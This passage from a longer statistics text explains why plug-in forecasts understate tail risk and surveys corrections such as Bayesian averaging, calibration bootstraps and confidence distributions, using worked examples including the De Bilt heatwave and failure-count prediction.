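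Jewson and colleagues illustrate the practical meaning with the example of a government that manages 1,000 flood defences, each designed to have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. If the method behind the designs is well calibrated, the government can expect ten failures a year and plan for them. If the designers had instead fitted a normal distribution to 50 annual values at each site, the expected number would be 13 or 14 according to the table, whatever the mean and variance at each site. With GEV fits and a true shape of −0.25, it would be 17.

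This example also shows why Jewson and colleagues judge methods by exceedance frequencies rather than trying to make return levels unbiased. Bias is an average over repeated samples from one fixed process, but a government has one sample from each of many rivers. However, if a method gives a 1 per cent exceedance probability at every possible parameter value, outcomes will exceed an average of 1 per cent of its forecast levels across any mixture of sites.

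Other simulations of extremes show errors in the same direction. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, studied the severity of ocean storms and found that plug-in distributions tended to be too concentrated, with forecasts too low for large values and too high for small ones.

### What makes the error larger or smaller

Jewson's reference charts, published in November 2025, extend the test to 18 models, with sample sizes from 5 to 200 and nominal probabilities from 1 in 2 to 1 in 500. Insurance companies fund this research, but anyone can rerun the simulations to check the figures.

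Sample size has a large effect on the error. The most extreme case Jewson describes for a GEV with shape −0.3 is a nominal 1-in-500 event forecast from ten values. The true probability is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15, so such events happen more than 25 times as often as predicted. With 30 values, the nominal and true probabilities start to differ at around the 10-year level, and with 130 values, at around the 50-year level. Even with 100 values, a nominal 400-year level is really a 160-year level.

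At the same shape, it takes about 85 values before a nominal 200-year level is really a 100-year level. (The conclusion of Jewson's paper attaches this pair of figures to a sample of 50, but the body of the paper gives 85, which fits better with the 89 years that Jewson and colleagues found for 50 values and a slightly less negative shape.)

Adding *predictors* makes the error worse. A predictor is a known quantity, such as the global mean temperature, that the model uses to let a parameter change over time. Each one adds a coefficient to estimate from the same data. With 100 values from a GEV with shape 0, a nominal 200-year level is really a 130-year level without predictors, and a 70-year level with a predictor on each of the three parameters, which doubles the number of parameters to six. Climate scientists often need predictors because the climate is changing, so they face larger errors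 than those found for the simple models.

The choice of estimator matters much less. Replacing maximum likelihood with probability-weighted moments reduced the error only slightly for the GEV, as did using the moment estimate for the normal. Jewson expects little more improvement from other point estimates.

Families with the same number of parameters can have different errors. With 30 values, the Gumbel, the logistic and the Fréchet distribution (a heavy-tailed family, here with its location known) appear to have the same error, while the normal and the Weibull differ from them. The Gumbel and the Fréchet must have the same error because the logarithm of a Fréchet variable is a Gumbel variable. The Weibull is also related to the Gumbel, but through the negative logarithm, so its upper tail corresponds to the Gumbel's lower tail.

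For the GEV, the error shrinks as the shape increases. With 50 values, the true return period of a nominal 50-year level rises from 32 years at the lowest shape in Jewson's chart to 40 at the highest. Jewson calls the dependence on shape relatively weak, which is fair for nominal 50-year levels but harder to accept for nominal 500-year levels, whose true return periods range from 87 to 220 years. A forecaster who is unsure of the shape cannot correct a nominal 500-year level with much confidence.

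Jewson also found that a standard reliability diagram, which plots true against nominal probability from 0 to 100 per cent, hides most of the problem. For a normal distribution fitted to ten values, the true exceedance probability at a nominal 10 per cent is 13.8 per cent, a gap of 3.8 points. At a nominal 0.1 per cent it is 1.04 per cent, a gap of less than one point, although the event is ten times as frequent as predicted. The more serious error looks smaller on the diagram, so Jewson plots return periods instead, which spreads out the tail.

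### The De Bilt heatwave of 2018

The Dutch town of De Bilt has a long temperature record. Several earlier studies had used it to show how to estimate the probability of a heatwave, by fitting a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the annual maxima by maximum likelihood. Jewson and colleagues returned to the example with 122 years of data, in which the 2018 heatwave reached 29.7 °C.

The location parameter of their GEV model rises in proportion to the global mean temperature. Fitted by maximum likelihood, the model gives the heatwave a return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. When they instead averaged over the same model's parameters, as a Bayesian would, the return period fell to 52 years. They had chosen the prior for its good calibration in simulations.

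The fitted shape, −0.32, helps to explain why the period fell. With this shape and the fitted scale of 1.66 °C, a return period of 90 years implies a location of about 25.7 °C in 2022. If we keep that location and scale but change the shape, the return period is 51 years at −0.28 and 227 years at −0.36. If these two shapes were equally probable, the chance of such a heatwave would be the average of 1.94 and 0.44 per cent, which is 1.19 per cent, or once in 84 years. That is already shorter than 90 years. Averaging the two return periods would give 139 years and wrongly suggest that the period rises, so a forecaster has to average the probabilities instead. The full calculation also allows for errors in the location, the scale and the trend.

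The trend matters here because the forecast is for the warm end of the record. For a normal model with a linear trend, the variance of the prediction error is

σ² (1 + 1/n + R₀/R)

where R₀ is the squared distance of the forecast year's predictor from its average, and R is the sum of the squared distances for all the years in the record. If the global temperature had risen steadily, R₀/R would be about 3/n in the final year. The estimated centre would then have a variance of 4/n times σ² at the end of the record, compared with 1/n in the middle. Attribution studies, which estimate how climate change has altered the probability of an event, usually need forecasts for the present climate, where this uncertainty is large.

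Jewson and colleagues also tried other families and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. The next table shows the maximum likelihood forecast and the forecasts from their three preferred models, all with a trend in the location. The AIC weights come from the maximum likelihood fits and sum to 100 across the six models they compared.

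| Model | Treatment of parameters | AIC weight | Return period in 2022, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEV | Maximum likelihood | 24.8 | 90 |
| GEV | Averaged | 24.8 | 52 |
| Normal | Averaged | 34.3 | 44 |
| Logistic | Averaged | 21.9 | 34 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its discussion of the example gives 34 years for the GEV and 52 for the logistic, but its conclusion reverses them. The conclusion must be right, because Jewson and colleagues say that the normal models in their plot give shorter return periods than the corresponding GEV models. The normal gives 44 years, so the GEV figure must be 52.

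Parameter uncertainty alone accounts for the drop from 90 to 52 years, since the family is the same in both rows. The remaining spread, from 52 to 34 years, comes from the choice of family. The data do little to settle that choice. The GEV fits slightly better than the normal, but its extra parameter gives it a lower AIC weight. Jewson and colleagues prefer the normal but admit that the decision is subjective, partly because AIC measures overall fit and does not test extrapolation into the tail.

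None of this weakens the case that climate change made the heatwave more likely. The heatwave's return period in the climate of 1901 was longer than any that Jewson and colleagues calculated.

### Why a confidence interval does not repair the forecast

Many studies do report parameter uncertainty, as a confidence interval around the return period or return level. Researchers usually compute it with a *parametric bootstrap*, in which they simulate many new data sets from the fitted distribution, refit the family to each one and report the range that contains, say, the middle 90 per cent of the results.

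Such an interval is useful because it shows how far the estimate might be from the true value. But it doesn't change the plug-in forecast at its center, so outcomes exceed that forecast's high quantiles just as often as they would without the interval.

In the waiting-time example, with ten waits that average 5 minutes, the fitted 99% point is 23.0 minutes, and an exact 90% confidence interval for the true 99% point runs from 14.7 to 42.4 minutes. Suppose a forecaster repeated the exercise many times with new samples, always using the lower end of the interval as the threshold. The next wait would exceed it 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 1%. The rate would be 2.3% for the fitted point and 0.2% for the upper end. A formula in Johnston gives the threshold that achieves 1%, which is 29.2 minutes for these data. This threshold lies inside the interval, but a reader cannot locate it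 from the interval alone.

A return level is a fixed property of the true distribution, and a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about that fixed number. Padoan and Rizzelli point out that estimating a return level leaves out the randomness of the future outcome. The plug-in distribution includes that randomness but leaves out uncertainty about the parameters. Anyone choosing the height of a wall needs to account for both, and reporting the interval next to the plug-in distribution does not combine them.

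Far enough into the tail, the combined forecast can fall outside the interval. Jewson and colleagues plotted their Bayesian return probabilities for De Bilt against a 90 per cent bootstrap interval for the maximum likelihood model. The Bayesian probabilities were higher than the maximum likelihood ones, but they stayed within the interval up to return periods of about 1,500 years and were above it only for longer periods.

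This happens because every curve in the bootstrap is a member of the family, while the average over the family has a heavier tail than its members. For example, averaging exponential distributions over the uncertainty in the mean gives a Pareto distribution, whose tail eventually lies above that of any exponential. In the waiting-time example, the averaged forecast crosses the upper confidence limit at about 103 minutes, where both give a probability of about one in 73,000 for a wait at least that long. For any longer wait, the averaged forecast gives the higher probability.

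## Predicting counts, runs of events and events never seen before

The forecasts so far have been for measurements such as waiting times and temperatures, and a forecast was too narrow if too many outcomes fell outside its range. A forecast of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a component fails or a patient dies, has no such range. The probability p of "yes" determines the whole predictive distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p), so there is no separate spread that could be too narrow.

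A Bayesian's forecast probability of success on one coin toss is the posterior mean of the success probability θ, because averaging Bernoulli distributions gives another Bernoulli distribution. Plugging that mean into the model gives the same forecast. The two forecasts differ only for questions about two or more tosses, a case that Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) work out in detail in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*.

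### Runs of failures

Let m be the posterior mean of θ and v its posterior variance. If θ were known, the chance of two failures in a row would be (1 − θ)². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so the Bayesian probability is

P(two failures) = (1 − m)² + v

The plug-in probability of two failures in a row is (1 − m)², which is too low by v. The plug-in probability of two successes in a row is also too low by v, and that of one of each is too high by 2v.

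Suppose a coin has given two successes in five tosses. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean is 5/12 and the posterior variance is 0.035. The Bayesian probability of two further failures is 0.375, compared with 0.340 for the plug-in. Both forecasters give the first failure a probability of 7/12, or about 0.58. If it happens, the Bayesian has seen four failures in six tosses and raises the probability of another to 0.64. The plug-in forecaster stays at 0.58, as though the first failure carried no information about the coin.

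The next table extends the comparison to longer runs and adds the maximum likelihood plug-in, which uses 2/5 for θ instead of the posterior mean.

| Failures in a row | Plug-in, maximum likelihood | Plug-in, posterior mean | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.186 |

The plug-in distribution for the number of successes in several tosses is too narrow in the usual sense that its variance is too small. For k tosses, the plug-in variance is k·m(1 − m) and the Bayesian variance is k·m(1 − m) + k(k − 1)v, where m is the probability of success that both methods give for a single toss and v is the posterior variance of the success probability. The extra term is zero for one toss and grows roughly with the square of k.

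For a run of fixed length, the gap between the Bayesian and plug-in probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but longer runs need much more data to make it equally small. After 200 successes in 500 tosses, the Bayesian probability of four failures in a row is 0.8 per cent higher than the plug-in probability, in relative terms. For twenty failures in a row, it is 28 per cent higher.

Engineers face this problem when they rely on backups. Polson and Zantedeschi consider four components, each with a mean failure probability of 0.1. If 0.1 is known to be right, all four fail together with probability 0.0001. If the true value is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the mean is the same, but the probability of a joint failure is 0.00065, more than six times as high. (The paper prints 0.00066, a rounding slip.) Almost all of that probability comes from the case where the true value is 0.19.

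If we know only that the mean failure probability is 0.1, the probability that all four components fail can lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. It reaches the upper limit if the components are either all certain to fail or all certain not to.

A frequentist can accept the averaging here if the failure rate really varies. If half of all batches have a failure rate of 1 per cent and half a rate of 19 per cent, then all four items in a set from the same batch will fail 0.065 per cent of the time. The dispute is about whether to average for a single design with one fixed, unknown failure rate.

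### Does the Bayesian forecast always do better?

Polson and Zantedeschi make the stronger claim that, for two or more tosses, the Bayesian forecast has a lower expected penalty than the plug-in at every θ between 0 and 1. They claim this holds under any scoring rule for which only the true distribution minimises the expected penalty. If so, the plug-in is *strictly dominated*, and nobody could defend it by disputing the prior.

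The proof does not establish this, because it treats the Bayesian predictive distribution as the correct distribution of the next tosses given the data. That is right if θ was drawn from the prior. For a coin with a fixed θ, the correct distribution is the one with that θ, and the Bayesian forecast may be further from it than the plug-in forecast is.

A fair coin gives a counterexample. Two tosses of it match half of the time. The plug-in probability of a match is m² + (1 − m)², where m is the posterior mean of the probability of success, and this is always at least a half. The Bayesian probability is higher by 2v, where v is the posterior variance, so it is further from the truth after every possible sample. After two successes in five tosses, the plug-in forecast is 51 per cent and the Bayesian forecast is 58 per cent.

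The same holds for the pair of tosses as a whole under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The log score can rank the forecasts differently. With five tosses of a fair coin and the Jeffreys prior, the Bayesian forecast has the lower expected log score, mainly because the plug-in scores so badly after lopsided samples. The counterexample also does not show whether some other method beats the plug-in everywhere.

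Aitchison's improvement for the normal distribution held at every true mean, but there is no such guarantee across scoring rules for coin tosses. Only the general theorem about the average over the prior still applies, so the choice of prior matters more.

A frequentist might even want to lower the plug-in figure, because the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of two failures is too high on average. Its mean over repeated samples is (1 − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)/n, while the true value is (1 − θ)². The fitted exponential also overstated, on average, the risk of exceeding a fixed threshold. After three failures in five tosses, the unbiased estimate is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.30, which is lower than all three figures for two failures in the table. But unbiasedness is a poor goal here, because after one failure in five tosses the unbiased estimate of the chance of two failures in a row is zero.

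### Events that have not happened yet

Maximum likelihood also produces forecasts of zero probability. If a component has survived n trials, its estimated failure probability is 0/n, so the plug-in forecast is that a failure on the next trial is impossible, whether n is three or three thousand.

Laplace's rule avoids this. With a uniform prior on θ, the probability of a success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. The probability of a failure after n trials without one is therefore 1/(n + 2), or just under 1 per cent for a hundred trials. The Jeffreys prior gives about half as much, 0.5/(n + 1). A sample with no failures contains hardly any information about how small the failure rate is, so it gives no good basis for choosing between the two. Both forecasts are more useful than zero, but someone with real knowledge of the component should use that knowledge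 instead.

If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, and so forecasting a zero probability of failure, and then seeing a failure on the next trial is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most 3.5 per cent for ten trials and 0.37 per cent for a hundred. These chances are small, but a forecast of zero means that a failure cannot happen.

Replacing zero with a better single estimate is still not enough for a longer forecast. After a hundred trials without a failure, suppose we want the chance of at least one failure in the next hundred. Maximum likelihood gives zero, plugging in Laplace's estimate of 1/102 gives 63 per cent, and averaging over the posterior with the uniform prior behind Laplace's estimate gives 50 per cent. By the Bayesian calculation, the plug-in figure is too high because the trials share an uncertain failure rate. This uncertainty makes failures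 cluster, so no failures and many failures are both more likely than the plug-in forecast implies.

The penalty for forecasting a probability of zero depends on the scoring rule. Squared error, by which Smith found the plug-in better for small exponential tail probabilities, penalises it lightly. The log score gives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and the average score then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

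The same problem arises with measurements when the fitted distribution has a maximum. For a uniform distribution from zero to an unknown upper limit, the maximum likelihood estimate of the limit is the largest of the n sample values. The next value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it exceeds the estimated limit with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 9 per cent after ten observations.

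A fitted GEV with a negative shape parameter also has a maximum, and the plug-in probability of exceeding it is zero. For the De Bilt heatwave, the figures given earlier imply a maximum of about 30.9 °C in the climate of 2022, only 1.2 °C above the 2018 heatwave.

Jewson's *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* gives the probability that a new value exceeds the fitted maximum. For a GEV whose location parameter depends on one predictor, this probability is about 5 per cent with ten observations and about 0.1 per cent with 200, and it is higher when the true shape parameter is more negative. The fitted maximum is below the true maximum in roughly half of all samples, but most of these errors go unnoticed because outcomes close to the true maximum are rare.

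### Wang Junxia's 3,000 metres

In 1993 the Chinese runner Wang Junxia ran 3,000 metres in 8 minutes 6.11 seconds. The world record at the end of 1992 was 8 minutes 22.62 seconds. Wang had already broken that record before this run, which took 6.1 seconds off her previous best, according to the South China Morning Post's *Riddle of runs that scorch record books*. Some people suspected drugs, but Smith noted in 1997 that neither Wang nor anyone in her training group had ever failed a test, so the only evidence was her time.

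Smith describes an analysis in which Robinson and Tawn asked whether Wang's time was consistent with the limit of what athletes could achieve. They took the five best performances by different women in each year from 1972 to 1992, fitted several extreme value models with a trend that levelled off, and calculated a confidence interval for the best possible long-term performance. The 95 per cent interval included Wang's time under every model, so the analysis could not rule out the record, although it showed that the record was very unusual.

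Smith argued for asking a predictive question instead: how likely was a time at least this good, given the results up to 1992 and given that someone would set a new record in 1993? He fitted a three-parameter Weibull distribution, which has a limiting best time, to the performances from 1980 onwards, with no trend and an uninformative prior. Averaging over the posterior gave a probability of about 0.0006, or one in 1,700.

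The two results are compatible. Smith's posterior gave a 92.5 per cent probability that Wang's time was beyond the limit, and therefore impossible, and a 7.5 per cent probability that the limit allowed it. A central 95 per cent interval for the limit excludes only 2.5 per cent at each end, so Smith's own model would also give an interval that included the time. But a possible time may still be very improbable in any one year. Among the parameter values that allowed Wang's time, the average probability of such a record was only about 0.8 per cent, and multiplying this by 7.5 per cent gives the predictive probability of 0.0006.

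A plug-in forecast would have depended on whether the single estimate fell within the 92.5 per cent, where every parameter value gives a probability of exactly zero. When Smith simulated similar data, the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability was often zero, which made the expected log penalty infinite and ruled out a comparison by log score.

The figure of 0.0006 is less reliable than it looks. Robinson and Tawn objected that Smith had ignored the trend, which Smith called a very reasonable point. In his simulations of the records model, none of the methods he tried had good coverage at nominal probabilities of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so there is little reason to trust the calibration of a probability as small as 0.0006. There is also a selection effect, because people examined this record because it was so surprising. Even if every model were right, a thousand new records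 in different events and years would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one with a predictive probability this low. The figure is also the probability of a time this fast under normal conditions. Turning it into a probability that an athlete took drugs would require knowing how common drug use was and how much it improved performance.

### How many units will fail

When some units in a group have failed in service, manufacturers often want to predict how many of the rest will fail in the next year. Their data come from the same group they are forecasting. This is the counting problem mentioned earlier. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* proves that the plug-in's coverage error, usually of order 1/n, does not vanish in this problem however large the group becomes.

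Suppose a forecaster uses n coin tosses to predict the number of heads in the next n. That number varies around its expected value nθ, where θ is the probability of heads, with variance nθ(1 − θ). The forecaster's estimate of nθ has the same variance. More data make the estimate of θ more accurate, but the forecaster multiplies it by a larger n, so the two sources of error stay equal in size. A nominal 95 per cent interval that treats the estimate of θ as exact allows only for the variation in the new tosses, so in large samples it covers 83 per cent of outcomes, whether n is a thousand or a million.

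For failures, let p be the probability that a surviving unit fails in the forecast period, and let ρ be the variance due to estimating p divided by the variance of the count when p is known. The limiting coverage of a nominal 95 per cent upper bound in the paper's theorem simplifies to

Φ(1.645 / √(1 + ρ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 88 per cent if ρ = 1 and 79 per cent if ρ = 3. As ρ grows, it falls towards 50 per cent, at which point the bound is no better than a coin toss. The value of ρ depends on how much the data reveal about the forecast period. It is large when few units have failed and the forecast reaches far ahead.

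The paper compares the plug-in with methods that allow for uncertainty in p. The *direct bootstrap* estimates p from each data set simulated by a parametric bootstrap, then averages the resulting distributions of the count. The *GPQ bootstrap* does the same after adjusting the estimates with an approximate pivot. The paper proves that the coverage of both methods approaches the correct level as the group grows. The next table gives their lower and upper 95 per cent bounds for three real data sets, assuming Weibull failure times.

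| Data | Failures so far | Plug-in | Direct bootstrap | GPQ bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, next 12 months | 80 of 10,000 | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 | 20 to 47 |
| Aircraft bearing cages, next 300 hours | 6 of 1,703 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 20 |
| Heat-exchanger tubes, next 7 years | 8 of 20,000 | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 | 23 to 1,890 |

With 80 failures, the plug-in range is only somewhat too narrow. Prediction is much harder for the heat-exchanger tubes, which come from the steam generators of nuclear power plants. Inspectors found one cracked tube in the first year, one in the second and six in the third, and wanted to know how many more would crack by the end of the tenth. The fitted distribution gives each remaining tube a 0.8 per cent probability of cracking in that time, so the expected number is about 159. The plug-in bounds of 138 and 180 account only for random scatter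 around 159. They don't allow for error in the 0.8 per cent figure, which could be badly wrong because it is based on eight cracks and extrapolated over seven years.

The corrected ranges are too wide to be much use for ordering spare parts. The paper suggests that the upper bounds may have no practical meaning except as a warning. The two bootstraps' upper bounds also differ by a factor of more than two, so neither can be trusted much. Their coverage is proven to become correct for large groups with many failures, but the proof does not guarantee correct coverage with only eight failures. A third method, which adjusts the nominal level of the plug-in bounds, also has correct coverage in the limit, but its calculations failed on these data.

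In simulations with 5,000 samples for each setting, the plug-in's coverage error persisted as the expected number of failures rose from 5 to 45. The error was larger when a smaller share of the units had failed before the forecast, so a manufacturer with a huge fleet and few failures has less information than the fleet's size suggests.

### One patient's risk

A doctor usually wants one probability for one patient. In this case, the plug-in and Bayesian forecasts agree if they use the same mean. In practice their means differ because medical modellers plug in estimates of logistic regression coefficients, and the risk is a nonlinear function of those coefficients.

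Suppose the log-odds of death are estimated at −3, which is a risk of 4.7 per cent. If the true value is equally likely to be −2 or −4, the risk is 11.9 or 1.8 per cent, and the mean is 6.9 per cent. Averaging raises risks below 50 per cent and lowers risks above it. The difference can change whether a patient should be treated. The expected benefit of treatment is a linear function of the risk, so the best decision given the doctor's beliefs is to treat if the mean risk exceeds a threshold.

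Sadatsafavi and Riley tested how much this matters with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7.0 per cent of whom died within 30 days. They drew samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients, fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors to each sample, and tested the predictions on the remaining patients. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size, with four priors and treatment thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 per cent.

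Their main measure was *net benefit*, which counts the treated patients who would have died and subtracts those treated unnecessarily, each weighted according to the threshold. At a 2 per cent threshold, 49 unnecessary treatments cancel one necessary one. They subtracted the net benefit of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was higher, and divided the result by the death rate.

The posterior mean had a higher average net benefit than the plug-in in all 36 combinations, although in one the difference was within simulation noise. With 500 patients and a 2 per cent threshold, net benefit averaged over the four priors was 0.0303 for the posterior mean and 0.0253 for the plug-in. The relative gain is about a fifth, but the absolute gain is small. It is equivalent, per 100,000 patients, to identifying 35 more of those who would die, with no extra unnecessary treatment.

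The gain was larger in small samples. With 250 patients, a flat prior and the 2 per cent threshold, the plug-in scored −0.0186, worse than treating everyone, while the posterior mean scored 0.0217. The plug-in would have needed about 520 patients to do as well. With the Jeffreys prior, which already makes extreme predictions less extreme, the plug-in would have needed only 327. With 1,000 patients, the differences were small under every prior.

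The second set of simulations used artificial data, with 81 combinations of outcome frequency, sample size and model complexity. The posterior mean did better than the plug-in when the threshold was at the lower quartile of the true risks, but worse at the upper quartile under all four priors. With a flat prior and the smallest samples, it scored 0.0823 at the upper quartile, compared with 0.0950 for the plug-in. These results are consistent with the decision theory, which guarantees that the posterior mean does best on average only if the true coefficients follow the prior. Sadatsafavi and Riley drew the coefficients from a different distribution, and real coefficients presumably don't follow the prior either.

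Averaging also changes the overall level of the predictions. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood predicts exactly as many deaths as occurred in the data used to fit it. The posterior mean predicts more deaths when most patients have risks below 50 per cent. In the smallest artificial samples, averaging moved the ratio of observed to predicted events about 0.05 further from 1 and made the spread of the predictions more accurate by a similar amount.

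For an individual patient, the choice of prior can change the predicted risk more than averaging does. Sadatsafavi and Riley predict the risk for "Sam", a 61-year-old with a heart attack, from a sample of 500 patients, 27 of whom died. The plug-in risk is 3.2 per cent with a flat prior and 4.4 per cent with a normal prior on the coefficients. Averaging adds about 0.4 points in each case. If the threshold for treatment is 4 per cent, Sam qualifies only with the normal prior, whether or not the doctor averages.

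## Choosing a correction, or keeping the single estimate

The methods below for widening a fitted distribution all assume that the family contains the true process. The waiting-time example is a good test of them because it has an exact answer to compare them with. In that example, the ten waits add up to 50 minutes, and the plug-in distribution puts the 99% point at 23.0 minutes, a level the next wait exceeds 2.26 per cent of the time.

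### An exact pivot

Let S be the sum of n waits and Z the next one. The calculation that gave the plug-in's exact error also shows that, for any positive t,

P(Z > tS) = (1 + t)^(−n)

The right-hand side does not depend on the unknown mean μ, so Z/S is a pivot. For ten waits, it equals 1 per cent when t is 0.585. Multiplying 0.585 by S, which is 50 minutes, gives a 99% point of 29.2 minutes. The next wait exceeds a 99% point computed this way exactly 1 per cent of the time, whatever μ is.

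Replacing t with y/50 gives the full predictive distribution, in which the chance of a wait longer than y minutes is (1 + y/50)^(−10). The correction raises the median only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes, but it raises the 99.9% point from 34.5 to 49.8 minutes. For the normal distribution with both parameters unknown, the pivot is the t ratio described earlier. With ten observations, it gives a 95% interval of ȳ ± 2.37s, which is 28% wider than the maximum likelihood plug-in interval.

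The heavier tail can prevent a forecaster from computing an expected loss. If losses are lognormal, the corrected distribution for the logarithm of the next loss is a t distribution, so the loss itself has an infinite mean at every sample size. The forecaster can still read quantiles off the distribution.

Some problems without an obvious pivot can still be solved exactly with a hypothesis test. The forecaster tests whether each possible future outcome could share its parameters with the data, and keeps the outcomes that the test does not reject. Tian and colleagues describe how this works for counts. Suppose a component has survived 100 trials and will face 100 more. If y failures occur in the 200 trials and the failure rate never changes, the chance that all of them fall in the second hundred is 6.1 per cent for y = 4 and 3.0 per cent for y = 5. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects five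 failures but not four, so the upper 95 per cent bound is four failures, whereas maximum likelihood would forecast none. Because counts are whole numbers, the coverage of such a bound is usually somewhat above 95 per cent.

Exact coverage holds on average over all samples, but some samples are visibly more informative than others. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox give the example of observations drawn uniformly between θ and θ + 1. If the smallest and largest are 0.98 apart, the data determine θ to within 0.02. If they are only 0.2 apart, θ could lie anywhere in a range of 0.8. A rule that ignored this spread could cover too often when it is large and too rarely when it is small, and still have the right average. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox therefore recommend that coverage be right among samples with the same spread.

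### Calibrating the quantile level

Most families have no exact pivot, but the forecaster can estimate how far the plug-in's coverage will fall short and use a more extreme quantile to compensate.

David Cox proposed doing this by formula in 1975. For waiting times, the approximate excess at nominal probability a is aL²/(2n), where L = ln(1/a). At a nominal 5 per cent with ten waits, the excess is 2.2 percentage points, so the forecaster subtracts it and uses the point with a 2.8 per cent chance of being exceeded under the fitted distribution, which is 18.0 minutes. The next wait exceeds this point 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for the uncorrected point. At a nominal 1 per cent the method fails, because the approximate excess is 1.06 points and subtracting it gives a negative probability.

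Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox mention a second version, which shifts the quantile by an amount that cancels the leading error. This gives a 99% point of 28.3 minutes, which the next wait exceeds 1.12 per cent of the time. The two versions agree in large samples, but with ten waits the second works well while the first gives no 99% point. Both need an explicit formula for the estimator's bias and variance and for the curvature of the coverage, and for many families nobody has one.

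Rudolf Beran's *calibration bootstrap* (1990) replaces the formula with simulation. For a 99% point, the steps are:

1. Fit the family to the data.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the fitted distribution, and refit the family to it.
3. Simulate one future outcome from the original fitted distribution.
4. Record the probability that the refitted distribution gives to values below this outcome.
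5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and find the level that 99 per cent of the recorded probabilities fall below.
6. Read off the quantile of the original fitted distribution at that level.

For the ten waits, step 5 gives a level of 99.71%, and the 99.71% point of the fitted distribution is 29.2 minutes. The answer is exact apart from simulation noise, because the recorded probabilities have the same distribution whatever the true mean is. In other families that distribution depends on the true parameters, so the simulation has to use estimates of them. Tian and colleagues report Beran's proof that the remaining coverage error is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for the plug-in.

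They also tested the method on two families that have a shape parameter, the gamma and the inverse Gaussian. It had the best coverage of the methods they compared, and for the gamma its coverage stayed close to the nominal level even in small samples. Given this coverage and the method's few assumptions about the family, it seems the best general choice for someone who needs good coverage and has no exact method. But it simulates data from the estimate, so it doesn't work for a component that has never failed. The maximum likelihood failure rate is then zero, and every simulated data set also contains no failures.

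### Averaging over the estimates that might have arisen

Ian Harris suggested in 1989 that a frequentist could average over members of the family without a prior. His method, the direct bootstrap from the failure-count example, averages the distributions fitted to simulated data sets. Harris showed that in large samples this average has a lower Kullback–Leibler risk than the plug-in for a broad class of families.

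It does less for coverage. For the ten waits, it gives a 99% point of 25.8 minutes, which the next wait exceeds 1.6 per cent of the time. This removes a little over half of the plug-in's excess over the nominal 1 per cent. Tian and colleagues show that its coverage error is still of order 1/n, and in their gamma and inverse Gaussian simulations it did no better than the plug-in.

The simulated estimates have the wrong distribution. They show which estimates would arise if the true mean were 5 minutes, but the forecaster needs to know which true means could have led to an estimate of 5. The two distributions differ because longer true means produce more scattered estimates. Of the simulated estimates, 11 per cent are above 7 minutes, while the distribution that gives exact coverage puts 18 per cent of its weight on true means above 7 minutes.

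A simple repair in this example is to replace each simulated estimate m with 5²/m before averaging. The 99% point then becomes 29.2 minutes. This repair is the GPQ bootstrap, one of the methods in the previous section for predicting the number of future failures. Tian and colleagues prove that it gives the same predictive distribution as the calibration bootstrap for every location-scale family.

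Kuboki derived weights in another way. He imagined a second, unobserved sample and weighted each estimate it might give by how plausible that estimate would be in light of the data. As the imaginary sample grows, its estimate approaches the true parameter, and for exponential families the weights approach the Bayesian posterior under the Jeffreys prior. Kuboki had set out to avoid using any prior, and he took this result as a new justification for the Jeffreys prior.

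*Predictive likelihood*, another non-Bayesian approach, gives each possible future outcome a likelihood after eliminating the parameters by conditioning or maximisation. Hall, Peng and Tajvidi, in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods*, argue that the resulting intervals do not correct for the curvature that causes the plug-in's coverage error, so their error is also of order 1/n. A method can therefore widen the forecast without removing much of the coverage error.

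### Confidence distributions

A *confidence distribution* combines a parameter's confidence intervals at all levels into a single distribution. Formally, it is a distribution function, computed from the data, whose value at the true parameter is uniformly distributed over repeated samples. For the ten waits, its 5% and 95% points are 3.2 and 9.2 minutes, the ends of the usual 90% confidence interval for the mean.

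A confidence distribution looks like a posterior distribution but needs no prior. Its 95 per cent intervals are computed by a method that includes the true mean in 95 per cent of samples, but a frequentist would not say that the distribution gives the probability that μ lies below 9.2 minutes.

The first of two ways to use the idea for prediction is to average the members of the family over the confidence distribution of the parameter. For the waiting times, this again gives (1 + y/50)^(−10). Tian and colleagues report that Shen, Liu and Xie proved in 2018 that prediction intervals built this way have the right coverage in large samples when there is one parameter. The theory for several parameters is incomplete because statisticians have not settled what a confidence distribution for a vector should be.

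The other way is to construct a distribution for the future outcome directly, without first constructing one for the parameter. Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, define a predictive distribution as a confidence distribution for the future outcome. Its 90% point is the upper 90% prediction bound, and the same holds at every other level. If q(x, y) is a pivot that increases with y and has distribution function Q, the predictive distribution function is Q(q(x, y)). They show that these distributions have lower average Kullback–Leibler divergence than the plug-in distribution under certain conditions, and are optimal in some settings where a change of units leaves the problem the same.

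Frequentists can therefore offer a full distribution, despite the complaint that they can offer only intervals, as long as everyone reads its probabilities as properties of the procedure.

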